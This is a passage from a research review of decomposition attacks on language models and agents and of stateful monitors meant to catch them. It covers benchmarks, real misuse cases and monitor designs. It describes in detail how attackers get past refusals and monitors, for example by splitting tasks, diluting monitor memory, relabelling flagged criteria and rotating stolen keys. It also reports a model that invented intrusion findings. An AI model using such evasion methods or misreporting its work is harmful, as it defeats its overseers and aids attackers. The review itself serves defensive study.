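The gain also depends on the model the attacker already has. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open models. Qwen2.5-72B got 68 per cent of the biology questions right alone and 78 per cent with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B got 73 per cent with or without that help. With help from Gemini 2.5, which refuses less, Qwen2.5-72B gained 20 points and Qwen3-235B gained 12. Llama-3.1-405B rose from 34 to 71 per cent with GPT-5, but its low starting point partly reflects its safety training, because it refused some of the direct questions.

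Brown and colleagues removed questions that small models could answer, which keeps the small model's baseline low and leaves more room for measured help. But three models had to agree on each answer, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, were open. A question too hard for every open model would probably have dropped out, so the benchmark can't measure much help beyond what the best open models already provide. The agreed answer also served as the correct one, so a mistake shared by all three models would count as correct.

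Hiding the purpose helped less in cybersecurity, because models refused fewer of these questions when they were asked openly. The estimate is rough, since each of the 15 questions accounts for almost 7 percentage points.

### Does a memory of earlier prompts help the defender?

Brown and colleagues also tested how well Llama Guard 3, a small open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, could tell parts of refused questions from parts of questions that models readily answer. Its AUC was 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of both attacks, it reached 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

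They then gave the monitor a memory of each user's earlier prompts. Reading the most recent prompts worked well when a large share of them were harmful, but failed when an attacker mixed in enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of memory. A second design kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to only 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama-3-70B.

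Most flags were still wrong. At a threshold that caught 90 per cent of harmful cases, only 13 to 19 per cent of the flags from the 30-prompt memory were correct. The paper lists the other 81 to 87 per cent as a false-positive rate, but the two figures add up to 100 in every row, so this appears to be the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users flagged. When only one prompt in 4,000 was harmful, 17 per cent of the memory's flags were still correct, while a monitor judging prompts one at a time was almost never right.

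### Agents that carry out the parts

DecompBench tests whether agents carry out harmful acts, such as tampering with audit records, stealing data or committing financial crime. Kothamasu and colleagues designed all 253 tasks to split naturally into steps, about six on average. The agent received each step with the conversation history cleared, but files and database changes from earlier steps remained.

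Three guard models (monitors like Llama Guard) judged the steps one at a time and labelled about 97 per cent of them harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 steps agreed with the guard models' labels 95 to 99 per cent of the time. However, if each step in a six-step attack had an independent 3 per cent chance of being flagged, a defender who reacted to the first flag would catch about 17 per cent of attacks (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17). Harmless tasks with many steps would set off alarms in the same way.

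The table compares whole tasks with split ones. The first six agents include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Measure | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Fully completed, six agents | 0–3% | 43–68% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any step. Even so, refusals nearly disappeared, and the agents completed about half of the tasks.

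Some of this gain probably comes from making the task easier rather than from hiding its purpose. The evidence is clearest for Qwen3-Coder-30B, because it refused few tasks to begin with. It completed 21 per cent of the whole tasks that it did not refuse and 33 per cent of the split ones. Refusals alone cannot explain that difference, unless the tasks it refused were unusually easy. The split version gave the agent small steps and a plan written by GPT-4o, which would also help with honest work. The other six agents attempted too few of the whole tasks to separate the two effects.

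As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 with its refusals removed. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it failed to complete any and passed only 6 per cent of the individual checks on its work, so model strength matters for these tasks. But they didn't give the weak model the split tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how far an attacker could get with only the plan and a weak model. Brown and colleagues ran that kind of control for their biology questions, and it accounted for a good part of the apparent gain.

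Refusals were involved in only 3 to 32 per cent of failed split attacks. In the rest, the agent tried but could not operate the systems correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers attribute this to overthinking, based on their reading of the transcripts. So the agents' mistakes protected the simulated workplace more than their safety training did. Defenders should not count on those mistakes as agents improve.

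DecompBench also favours the attacker by design, since every task in it splits cleanly. Real goals may be harder to divide. On MT-AgentRisk, which adapts tasks from older tests, agents refused 20 to 55 per cent of whole tasks and 7 to 24 per cent of split ones.

### The same parts in one prompt, one conversation or several

The first two studies compare a hidden purpose with an openly stated one. Isak and Dressman asked the narrower question of whether it matters how the parts reach the model once an attacker has disguised them. An expert wrote a list of parts for each of the two projects and gave each part an innocent pretext. The researchers delivered the list in a single prompt, over successive turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions with a new agent each time. In the separate sessions, each agent received only the earlier results it needed, if any, and not the conversation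 that had produced them.

The study covered nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with 20 runs for each combination of model, project and delivery method, for a total of 1,080 runs. The average success rate rose from 18.7 per cent in a single prompt to 26 per cent over several turns and 37.4 per cent over separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures each time, which suggests that the models were less likely to link the parts to the overall goal.

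These percentages depend on a scoring list. For each project, Isak and Dressman listed the pieces that a finished result would need, eight for the phishing kit and six for the weapon. A language model judged each run and awarded one point for each piece present. A run passed if it earned at least 50 per cent of the points. Isak and Dressman chose partial credit because a strict test would treat an almost complete result the same as no result.

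To see what the threshold means, suppose the goal is a birthday party and the list gives one point each for a date, a venue, a guest list, invitations, a cake, music, games and decorations. A plan with a guest list, invitations, music and games reaches the four-point threshold even though it has no date or venue, while a plan with a date, a venue and a cake falls one point short. Isak and Dressman describe both the threshold and the equal weights as conventions, and say that other choices would change the success rates.

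Some points are also easier to earn than they should be. A model earns two of the eight phishing points for leaving out something that would give the attack away. GPT-5.6 Sol earned each of these in 22 per cent of its runs, but never earned any of the other six. Two points are too few to pass, but a model that also produces two useful pieces could pass.

Results varied widely between models. Isak and Dressman single out Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 as models whose scores did not rise meaningfully with separate sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the weapon project, however the parts were sent. The researchers say their sample is too small to rank individual models, and two projects are too few to show how far the average would hold for other kinds of harm.

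The study measures compliance, graded by how complete the result is. It has no equivalent of Brown and colleagues' weak model, and it did not test what an attacker could achieve with a search engine or an unprotected open model. The rise to 37.4 per cent therefore shows that separate sessions weaken a safeguard, but not that attackers get anything they could not have found elsewhere.

### How much comes from repeated attempts?

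A longer attack usually gives the attacker more chances to succeed. In 2025, Yang and colleagues argued that much of the success of multi-turn attacks comes from repeated attempts. If so, some of the success that seems to come from gradually disguising the request is due to retrying.

The results of Isak and Dressman leave room for this explanation. In their separate sessions, a simulated attacker kept talking to each agent until it had finished its part, while the single-prompt version put everything into one message. Suppose that every model had the average single-prompt success rate of 18.7 per cent and that attempts were independent. Two attempts would then succeed at least once with probability

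1 − (1 − 0.187)² ≈ 34 per cent,

and three attempts with probability 46 per cent. The 37.4 per cent for separate sessions lies between the two. Real models differ in how often they comply, which makes repetition less effective on average than this calculation suggests. It still shows that a fair comparison would give each form of delivery the same number of attempts.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, applied such limits to five published attacks that gradually steer a conversation towards a harmful answer. They first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then allowed at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Three attacks lost between 12 and 36 percentage points, depending on the target model. The other two changed by less than 8 points, and one of these, Crescendo, did slightly better on three of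 the four models.

Success rates also depended on the judge. Each attack had come with its own test of success, and some were lenient. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, one attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 71 to 12 per cent on the same conversations. The table shows the combined effect of a limited budget and three judges on attacks against GPT-5.

| Attack | Original budget and judge | Limited budget, three judges |
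|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and Chain of Attack falls from first to third. A reader who compared only the published success rates would be wrong about which attack works best against GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues also compared repeated runs of one strategy with runs that each used a different strategy prepared in advance. After enough runs, the two reached similar success rates, so random variation between attempts could replace much of the careful planning. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument but doesn't settle it, because Zhang and colleagues did not test it directly. A direct test would send a single harmful prompt as many times as a multi-turn attack contacts the model.

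Repetition also can't explain the results for GPT-5 in the biology test. Brown and colleagues gave the split attack and all four jailbreaks the same limit of twelve calls, and the split attack still got 51 per cent of the questions right, compared with 19 per cent for the best jailbreak.

### What attackers have done in practice

The main evidence about real misuse comes from the companies whose models attackers used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, under the pretext that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and gave these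 to separate instances of Claude.

The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. But the model overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything it reported.

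Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. The pretext hid the purpose of the individual tasks but not the unusual pattern of activity. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

Outsiders can verify little of this. The account includes no victims' names and no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own systems. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's own, based on the volume and timing of requests. Nobody knows how many of the tasks Claude would have refused without the pretext and the splitting, so readers also can't tell from the account how much these contributed.

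Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse. One case comes close to the simplest form of refusal-trigger minimisation. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to run a pro-Russian radio operation, including a system that scored staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the operator relabelled them in neutral terms and kept the scoring. When Claude refused to help name real people as militants, the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead.

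Outside evidence supports parts of this case. Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had reported on the radio station's links to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. In another case, a Russian espionage group stole data through hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July 2026. Such reports help confirm that an operation or technique was real, but how the model was used remains visible mainly to Anthropic.

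Some attackers hid who they were as well as what they wanted. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let customers' software use a model. The activist rotated through the keys so their requests blended in with those of the rightful owners, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. A monitor that tracks each account's history would have recorded fragments of the attack mixed with a legitimate customer's work.

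Attackers may split a task for speed rather than to disguise it. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations had a lead agent divide the work among many others running in parallel, as software developers do to speed up ordinary projects. A defender therefore can't treat a split task as a sign of concealment.

Other requests need no disguise because they are ordinary. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI report of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model for cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants also do. Brown and colleagues also cite the January 2025 bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel, in which one person died and seven were injured. Police said the bomber had used ChatGPT. He reportedly asked about explosives, ammunition and fireworks laws, but did not ask directly how to build a bomb. This resembles decomposition,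 but the reported questions do not show that he chose them to avoid a refusal, or that the answers gave him anything he could not have looked up.

Attackers may state their purpose openly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which exposed those operations to OpenAI.

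The publicly known cases are all ones that somebody noticed. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had found them. An attacker whose requests never raised suspicion would not be among them. The cases can show that hiding the purpose sometimes gives an attacker more time, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

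A company may also see only part of an operation it finds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the attackers the company disrupted appeared to use several AI models. In one case, an influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could ban the accounts used to write the prompts, but the videos would have appeared on systems it does not monitor.

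## Can a monitor tell when a conversation turns harmful?

A stateful monitor can combine weak signs of harm from a whole conversation. But it also has to act before the model gives the answer that completes a harmful goal, without cutting off users who have no such goal.

### Adding up suspicion

The simplest stateful rule keeps a running sum. Suppose a classifier gives each message t a suspicion score sₜ between 0 and 1. The sum starts at zero, and after each message it becomes

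Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k).

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary messages. A message that scores above k raises the sum, and one that scores below k lowers it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a fixed level.

Take five messages with scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and let k be 0.2.

| Message | Score | Change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
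| 1 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 1.1 |

A stateless monitor with a limit of 0.8 per message would let all five messages through, but the running sum crosses an alarm level of 1.0 at the fifth.

Harmless messages in between lower the sum. If the attacker sends a message that scores 0 after each of the first four, the sum never rises above 0.4, and the alarm does not go off. The sum cannot fall below zero, however, so an attacker can't use a long harmless chat to offset the scores of later messages.

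Statisticians call this rule CUSUM, for cumulative sum. It comes from Page's 1954 work on detecting changes in a stream of measurements. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks and cites a proof that no other rule detects a change faster at the same rate of false alarms. *SafeDream* first converts each score to log-odds, so near-certainty counts for much more than mild suspicion. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2 and 0.99 becomes about 4.6. It then sets the allowance k to the average log-odds in harmless conversations.

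The proof assumes that scores average below k in harmless conversations and above k once an attack begins. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this assumption on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Its running-sum monitor flagged clean conversations slightly more often (15.1 per cent) than successful jailbreaks (12.1 per cent). The attacks came from public collections and were not adapted to the monitor.

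Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to decomposition, which removes the upward drift in scores that the rule depends on. The problem is therefore more with the scores than with how they are added. If each message looks harmless on its own, no way of adding the scores will reveal the harm. In the secret-number game, for example, all twenty questions would get the same low score. In such cases the monitor has to judge each message in light of the earlier ones.

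### The closure turn as a stopping problem

Shen and colleagues ask whether the next answer would complete the harmful goal. In their setup, the user sends a question, the model drafts an answer, and the monitor reads the draft together with the conversation so far. The monitor then either passes the draft to the user or replaces it with a refusal. They define the closure turn as

t* = min { t : Suff(hₜ₋₁, qₜ, rₜ; g) = 1 }.

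Here hₜ₋₁ is the conversation already delivered, qₜ the new question, rₜ the draft answer and g the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 when this information would be enough for a capable actor to achieve g. If that never happens, t* is infinite, as in harmless conversations and failed attacks.

The monitor needs to see the draft because closure depends on what the model is about to reveal, which can't be determined from the questions alone. If the draft reply to the twentieth question in the secret-number game is "I'd rather not tell you", two candidates remain and there is nothing to block. The drawback is that the model has to write every answer before the monitor can decide whether to block it.

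In use, the monitor is not given the goal or the closure turn. At each turn it must either stop now or wait for more evidence, which mathematicians call a stopping problem. Shen and colleagues score its choice as follows.

| Conversation | Monitor's first block | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never | Reward |
| Harmless | At any turn | Penalty for a false alarm |
| Harmful | At the closure turn | Reward |
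| Harmful | Before the closure turn | Penalty that shrinks as the block gets closer |
| Harmful | After the closure turn, or never | Penalty for a miss |

One version of the score gives an early block partial credit equal to the turn of the block divided by the closure turn. A block at turn 3 when closure comes at turn 4 scores 0.75, or 0.56 in a stricter version that squares the ratio. Without a penalty for early blocks, a monitor could score perfectly on attacks by blocking every one at the first turn. The defender sets the penalties according to how many interrupted conversations they would accept to avoid one missed attack.

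### Training and testing TurnGate

To train a monitor for this task, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, with the closure turn marked in the harmful ones. An automated attacker produced the harmful dialogues by pursuing 400 goals, choosing each question based on earlier answers and going back to try another route when it got stuck. After every answer, a judge model assessed whether the attacker had enough information for its goal, and the dialogue ended at the first turn where it did. The researchers had a second model recheck the marked turns and verified that the information had still been insufficient one turn earlier.

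The same program produced the harmless dialogues by pursuing legitimate goals that involve similar technical terms, so a monitor could not do well just by reacting to those terms.

Their monitor, TurnGate, is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning with rewards like those in the table above. The next table compares it with other monitors on goals left out of training.

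| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| Same model, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the questions | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and answers | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
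| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Llama Guard passed nearly everything, harmful or not. It is built to recognise content that breaks a policy, and little in these dialogues did so openly. The second row shows that marking the turn at which a dialogue becomes harmful helps. When the researchers told the model only which dialogues were harmful, and not at which turn, it caught most attacks but usually blocked them too early, and blocked 39 per cent of the harmless dialogues.

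The table gives less support to the argument for reading the draft answers, which for now rests more on logic than on measurement. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it could read the answers than when it saw only the questions, although it also raised half as many false alarms. One version was told to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content and the other to judge where the series of questions was leading, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the answers. Training TurnGate on the questions alone would be a fairer test, but the main results include no such version.

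Reinforcement learning cut TurnGate's misses from 37.9 to 17.7 per cent. Blocks at the exact closure turn rose by 7 percentage points and early blocks by 13, so most of the improvement came from stopping attacks sooner than necessary. An early block still prevents the harm. The share of harmless dialogues allowed through fell only slightly, from 84.0 to 83.4 per cent, although a monitor that acts on early evidence could also block innocent users who produce the same evidence.

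TurnGate still blocked about one harmless dialogue in six, which would be far too many for a service where misuse is rare. These dialogues were deliberately difficult, so it would probably block ordinary users less often. The percentages also rest on fewer independent cases than the number of dialogues suggests, because the test set has about 60 harmful and 60 harmless goals, with about 20 dialogues for each goal.

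Some attacks in the data are poorly disguised. In one published example, the last of three questions openly mentions a phishing website. TurnGate blocked the conversation at that turn, while Qwen Guard (another open guard model) and GPT-5.2 with access to the answers both let it through. GPT-5.2 reading only the questions had already blocked it at the second turn, where the word "phishing" appeared but the answer gave only defensive advice. In a harmless example about the sociology of drug trafficking, Qwen Guard and both versions of the GPT-5.2 monitor raised false alarms, each at a different turn.

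### When the attacker can try again

Those results come from recorded dialogues, in which the attacker can't react to being blocked. Shen and colleagues also ran a live test against a model protected by TurnGate. When the monitor blocked an answer, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. The attack success rate rose from 0.26 with the smallest budget, a single round of five attempts, to just under 0.68 with the largest, five such rounds.

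The other defences did worse. At the largest budget, attacks succeeded about 77 per cent of the time against Intention Analysis, which asks a model to infer the user's purpose, and Qwen Guard did little better than no defence. But an attacker who kept trying still got past TurnGate on about two-thirds of the goals. If each of five rounds had an independent 26 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on 78 per cent of the goals, so some goals seem to have remained hard to achieve even with repeated attempts.

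The test puts the monitor at one disadvantage. TurnGate reads only the current line of conversation, which no longer includes the blocked attempt once the attacker backs up and starts again. A service that counted blocks for each account could step in sooner.

TurnGate also lost much of its accuracy in an unfamiliar field. The table shows how it did when the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on the other.

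| Tested on | Trained on | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful dialogues missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 92.9% | 20.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 86.3% | 50.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 97.4% | 11.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 73.9% | 41.2% |

Even with the wrong training, TurnGate did better overall than monitors with no special training, and Shen and colleagues conclude that it infers hidden intent from how a dialogue develops. But misses more than doubled in both directions, which suggests that it had also learned what a complete set of information looks like in a particular field. If so, a defender would have to retrain it for each new kind of harm.

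Choosing the closure turn is partly a matter of judgement. Someone who already knows half of what they need reaches closure earlier than a beginner, and another judge model might mark a different turn, so Shen and colleagues describe their labels as estimates.

### The harm window

A chatbot does harm mainly through the information it gives, but an agent can also do harm by acting. Pramod and colleagues therefore look for the moment of harm in what the agent does. They mark three points in each conversation:

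- E, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful
- O, the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal
- X, the first tool call at or after O, which carries the goal out

The harm window runs from E to X, and a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside it. In one example, an agent steals data over a conversation of 72 messages. It first commits to a harmful step at message 25, commits to the final goal at message 67 and carries it out at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early to justify, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been stolen.

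The monitors' test set contained 582 harmful decompositions and a similar number of harmless ones. The harm windows had a median length of ten messages. The table shows four monitors, all running on the open model Gemma 4, with the false-positive rate held to 10 per cent.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful cases flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
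| The purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first step picks out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing, which AUC does not measure. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early.

Some of the early flags were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful in only one case. The monitor that judged the whole conversation often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message outside the window. With this corrected, it did about as well as the monitor that judged actions. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors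 by 14 to 27 percentage points. The strict scores therefore overstate the problem for a defender who only wants to stop attacks.

In other ways, the test makes the monitors' timing look better than it is. The researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the same data they used to score its timing. When they set thresholds on separate data, the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of the window is also uncertain, because language models placed it. In a check on 40 conversations, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5 per cent of the time.

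Stronger evidence of a problem is that monitors flag conversations even when the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations up to a certain point and had the agent decline there. When it declined at what would have been its first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the copies on most of the models tested. The monitor that judged the whole conversation gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on all but the smallest model.

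Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, since the agent did nothing wrong. A company might still want to know that a user had asked for something harmful, but blocking a conversation in which the model is already refusing adds no protection. The flags also show that the monitors reacted to talk of harm as well as to harmful action, much as models overrefuse prompts that contain an alarm word.

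The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction for the agent in an email or web page. On these attacks, the monitor that judged actions put its first flag inside the window 95 per cent of the time, even though the windows had a median length of only two messages. Short windows therefore do not explain why timing is difficult. In a decomposition attack the evidence builds up gradually, so there are many places to flag too soon, whereas an injected instruction arrives all at once.

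Pramod and colleagues ran only an exploratory test with attackers who try to evade the monitor. They say that good performance on their benchmark does not show that a monitor is robust to a deliberate adversary.

### Three ways to carry history forward

TurnGate rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so each check takes longer as the conversation grows. Three other designs from 2026 handle the history differently. They all work on the conversation's text, unlike monitors that read a model's activations.

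*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, built by the company Highflame, that keeps a compact memory and updates it after each message. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Zscaler, describes one that summarises each message separately and then compares the summaries. In *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from Texas A&M University trained the defended model itself to assess the conversation before each answer, instead of using a separate monitor.

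| System | Built and tested by | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | Albrethsen and colleagues, Highflame | 83% caught | About 3.5% flagged | No, fixed transcripts |
| Hierarchical detector | Hu and colleagues, Zscaler | 92.1% caught | 2.8% flagged | No, fixed transcripts |
| TRACE | Miah and colleagues, mainly Texas A&M | Attack success cut from 74.9% to 14.5% | 93.3% fully answered | Yes, to the model's answers |

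Each team tested its own system on its own selection of data, so the rows don't rank the designs.

### DeepContext: a learned memory

DeepContext turns each user message into a list of numbers and feeds it to a recurrent network, a type of network that carries a state from one step to the next. The state is a list of 2,048 numbers, and each entry follows the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ cₜ.

Here cₜ is a proposed new value, based on the latest message and the old state, and zₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to move towards it. Suppose one entry tracks suspicion and stands at 0.8 when an innocent message arrives with a proposed value of 0.1. If z is 0.9, the entry drops to 0.17. If z is 0.05, it only drops to 0.765. A harmless message that scores below k always lowers the running sum, but this network can learn from examples when to keep the suspicion entry high. The final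 classifier also receives the latest message directly, so it can flag an openly harmful request even when that entry is still low.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on about 437,000 conversations and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless chats. It caught 83 per cent of the attacks, and 86 per cent of its flags were correct, which means roughly 28 false alarms. The best of nine competitors, which included products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, caught 61 per cent. Some of the test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, although the conversations themselves were different. That probably gave DeepContext an advantage over products trained on other material.

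DeepContext raised the alarm after 4.24 turns on average, in attacks with a median length of seven. The test did not take account of when each attack reached closure, so this figure doesn't show how often the alarm came in time. The average can also mislead, because Qwen3Guard was faster, at 3.12 turns, but caught only 36 per cent of the attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues suspect that these were mainly the obvious ones. DeepContext also builds its memory from the user's messages, so it can't check what the model is about to reveal, which is the weakness that Shen and colleagues describe.

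In the same study, Albrethsen and colleagues found that a general guard model can do worse when it sees more of the conversation. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.51 when it read the last five turns and 0.42 when it read the whole conversation. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers think the harmless turns diluted the signal. Reading only a few recent turns helps with that, but an attacker can then push the harmful messages out of view, as in Brown and colleagues' test.

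### A hierarchical detector

Hu and colleagues try to keep the full history of a conversation without comparing every token with every other, which would take almost 38 million comparisons in each layer of the network for 24 messages of 256 tokens. The first level of their detector reads each message separately and produces a summary of it and a representation of each token. The second level compares the summaries to find patterns such as gradual escalation, and can look back at individual tokens in any message when the summaries leave out something important.

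On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1 per cent of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8 per cent of harmless conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative tested, caught 78.3 per cent and flagged 5.8 per cent. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second level with a simple average of the message summaries, the detector caught 75.6 per cent. Much of its performance therefore came from how it related the messages to one another.

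These are the best detection figures of the four systems, but they come from an easier task. The detector gives one verdict per conversation, based on everything except the model's final answer. In the training data, a conversation counts as a jailbreak if any of the model's answers contains harmful content. The detector's input may therefore include an earlier harmful answer, and recognising harm that has already happened is easier than predicting it. Hu and colleagues explain how the detector could produce a score after every turn, but they report results only for the verdict on each conversation.

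The figures also give little evidence of how well the detector handles decomposition. Only about 4 per cent of the jailbreaks in the training data split a task into innocent-looking questions, while half presented the request as something respectable, such as research or fiction. The detector keeps only the most recent 24 messages, and some test conversations had as many as 102, so it can lose the start of a long attack. Hu and colleagues leave robustness to adaptive attackers for future work.

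### TRACE: a graded response

TRACE adds a middle course between passing a doubtful conversation and blocking it. Before each answer, the model lists any signs of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as gradual escalation, claims of authority and splitting a task. It then writes the strongest argument that the conversation is innocent and the strongest argument that it is harmful, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. From these it derives a risk score, which determines what it does next.

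| Risk score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless request | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless request | Answer |
| 3 | Conversation heading towards harm | Answer with caution |
| 4 | Disguised harmful request | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Decline |

Miah and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to tell when a conversation turns harmful, using conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had annotated. During reinforcement learning, they penalised a risk score one point too low twice as much as one a point too high, because missing an attack is the more dangerous error.

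They then ran seven automated attack methods against the trained model. Average attack success fell from 74.9 to 14.5 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent for the best alternative, STAIR, a model that also reasons about safety before it answers. Success rates ranged from 1.7 to 21.7 per cent across the seven methods. Two of the methods were not used in training, and they succeeded 20.0 and 19.2 per cent of the time, so the defence did not depend entirely on having seen an attack before. The same training cut average success against Qwen3-8B from 77.0 to 13.8 per cent.

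TRACE achieved this without much overrefusal. It fully answered 93.3 per cent of harmless but sensitive requests, about the same as the original model, while STAIR answered 53.1 per cent. However, both tests behind these averages use single requests, so they don't measure how often TRACE would turn away a user in a long, innocent conversation about a sensitive subject, which is the hardest case for a stateful defence.

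During attacks, the model answered 97 per cent of the time at the first turn, but by the seventh it declined 76 per cent of the time. It almost never reported signs of manipulation in harmless conversations. Writing out the assessment adds about 250 tokens per turn in a harmless conversation and about 520 in an attack, so users wait longer for a reply.

These attackers adapted by choosing each message after seeing the model's last answer, as in the live test of TurnGate, but none set out to exploit how TRACE works. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the eleven signs could treat them as further refusal triggers and write messages that avoid them, or could try to manipulate the assessment itself. TRACE also makes its assessment before it writes the answer, so no separate system checks whether the answer completes the goal.

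### Can an alarm level come with a guarantee?

A monitor that scores conversations needs a threshold for raising the alarm. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a way to set one that guarantees a chosen detection rate. The defender collects a set of attack conversations, marks the last turn at which each could still be stopped in time, and picks the least strict threshold that stops enough of them by then. To guarantee a detection rate of γ using n attacks, the threshold must stop at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. With 99 attacks and a target of 90 per cent, that means 90 attacks. A new attack will then be stopped in time with a probability of at least 90 per cent, whatever classifier produced the scores.

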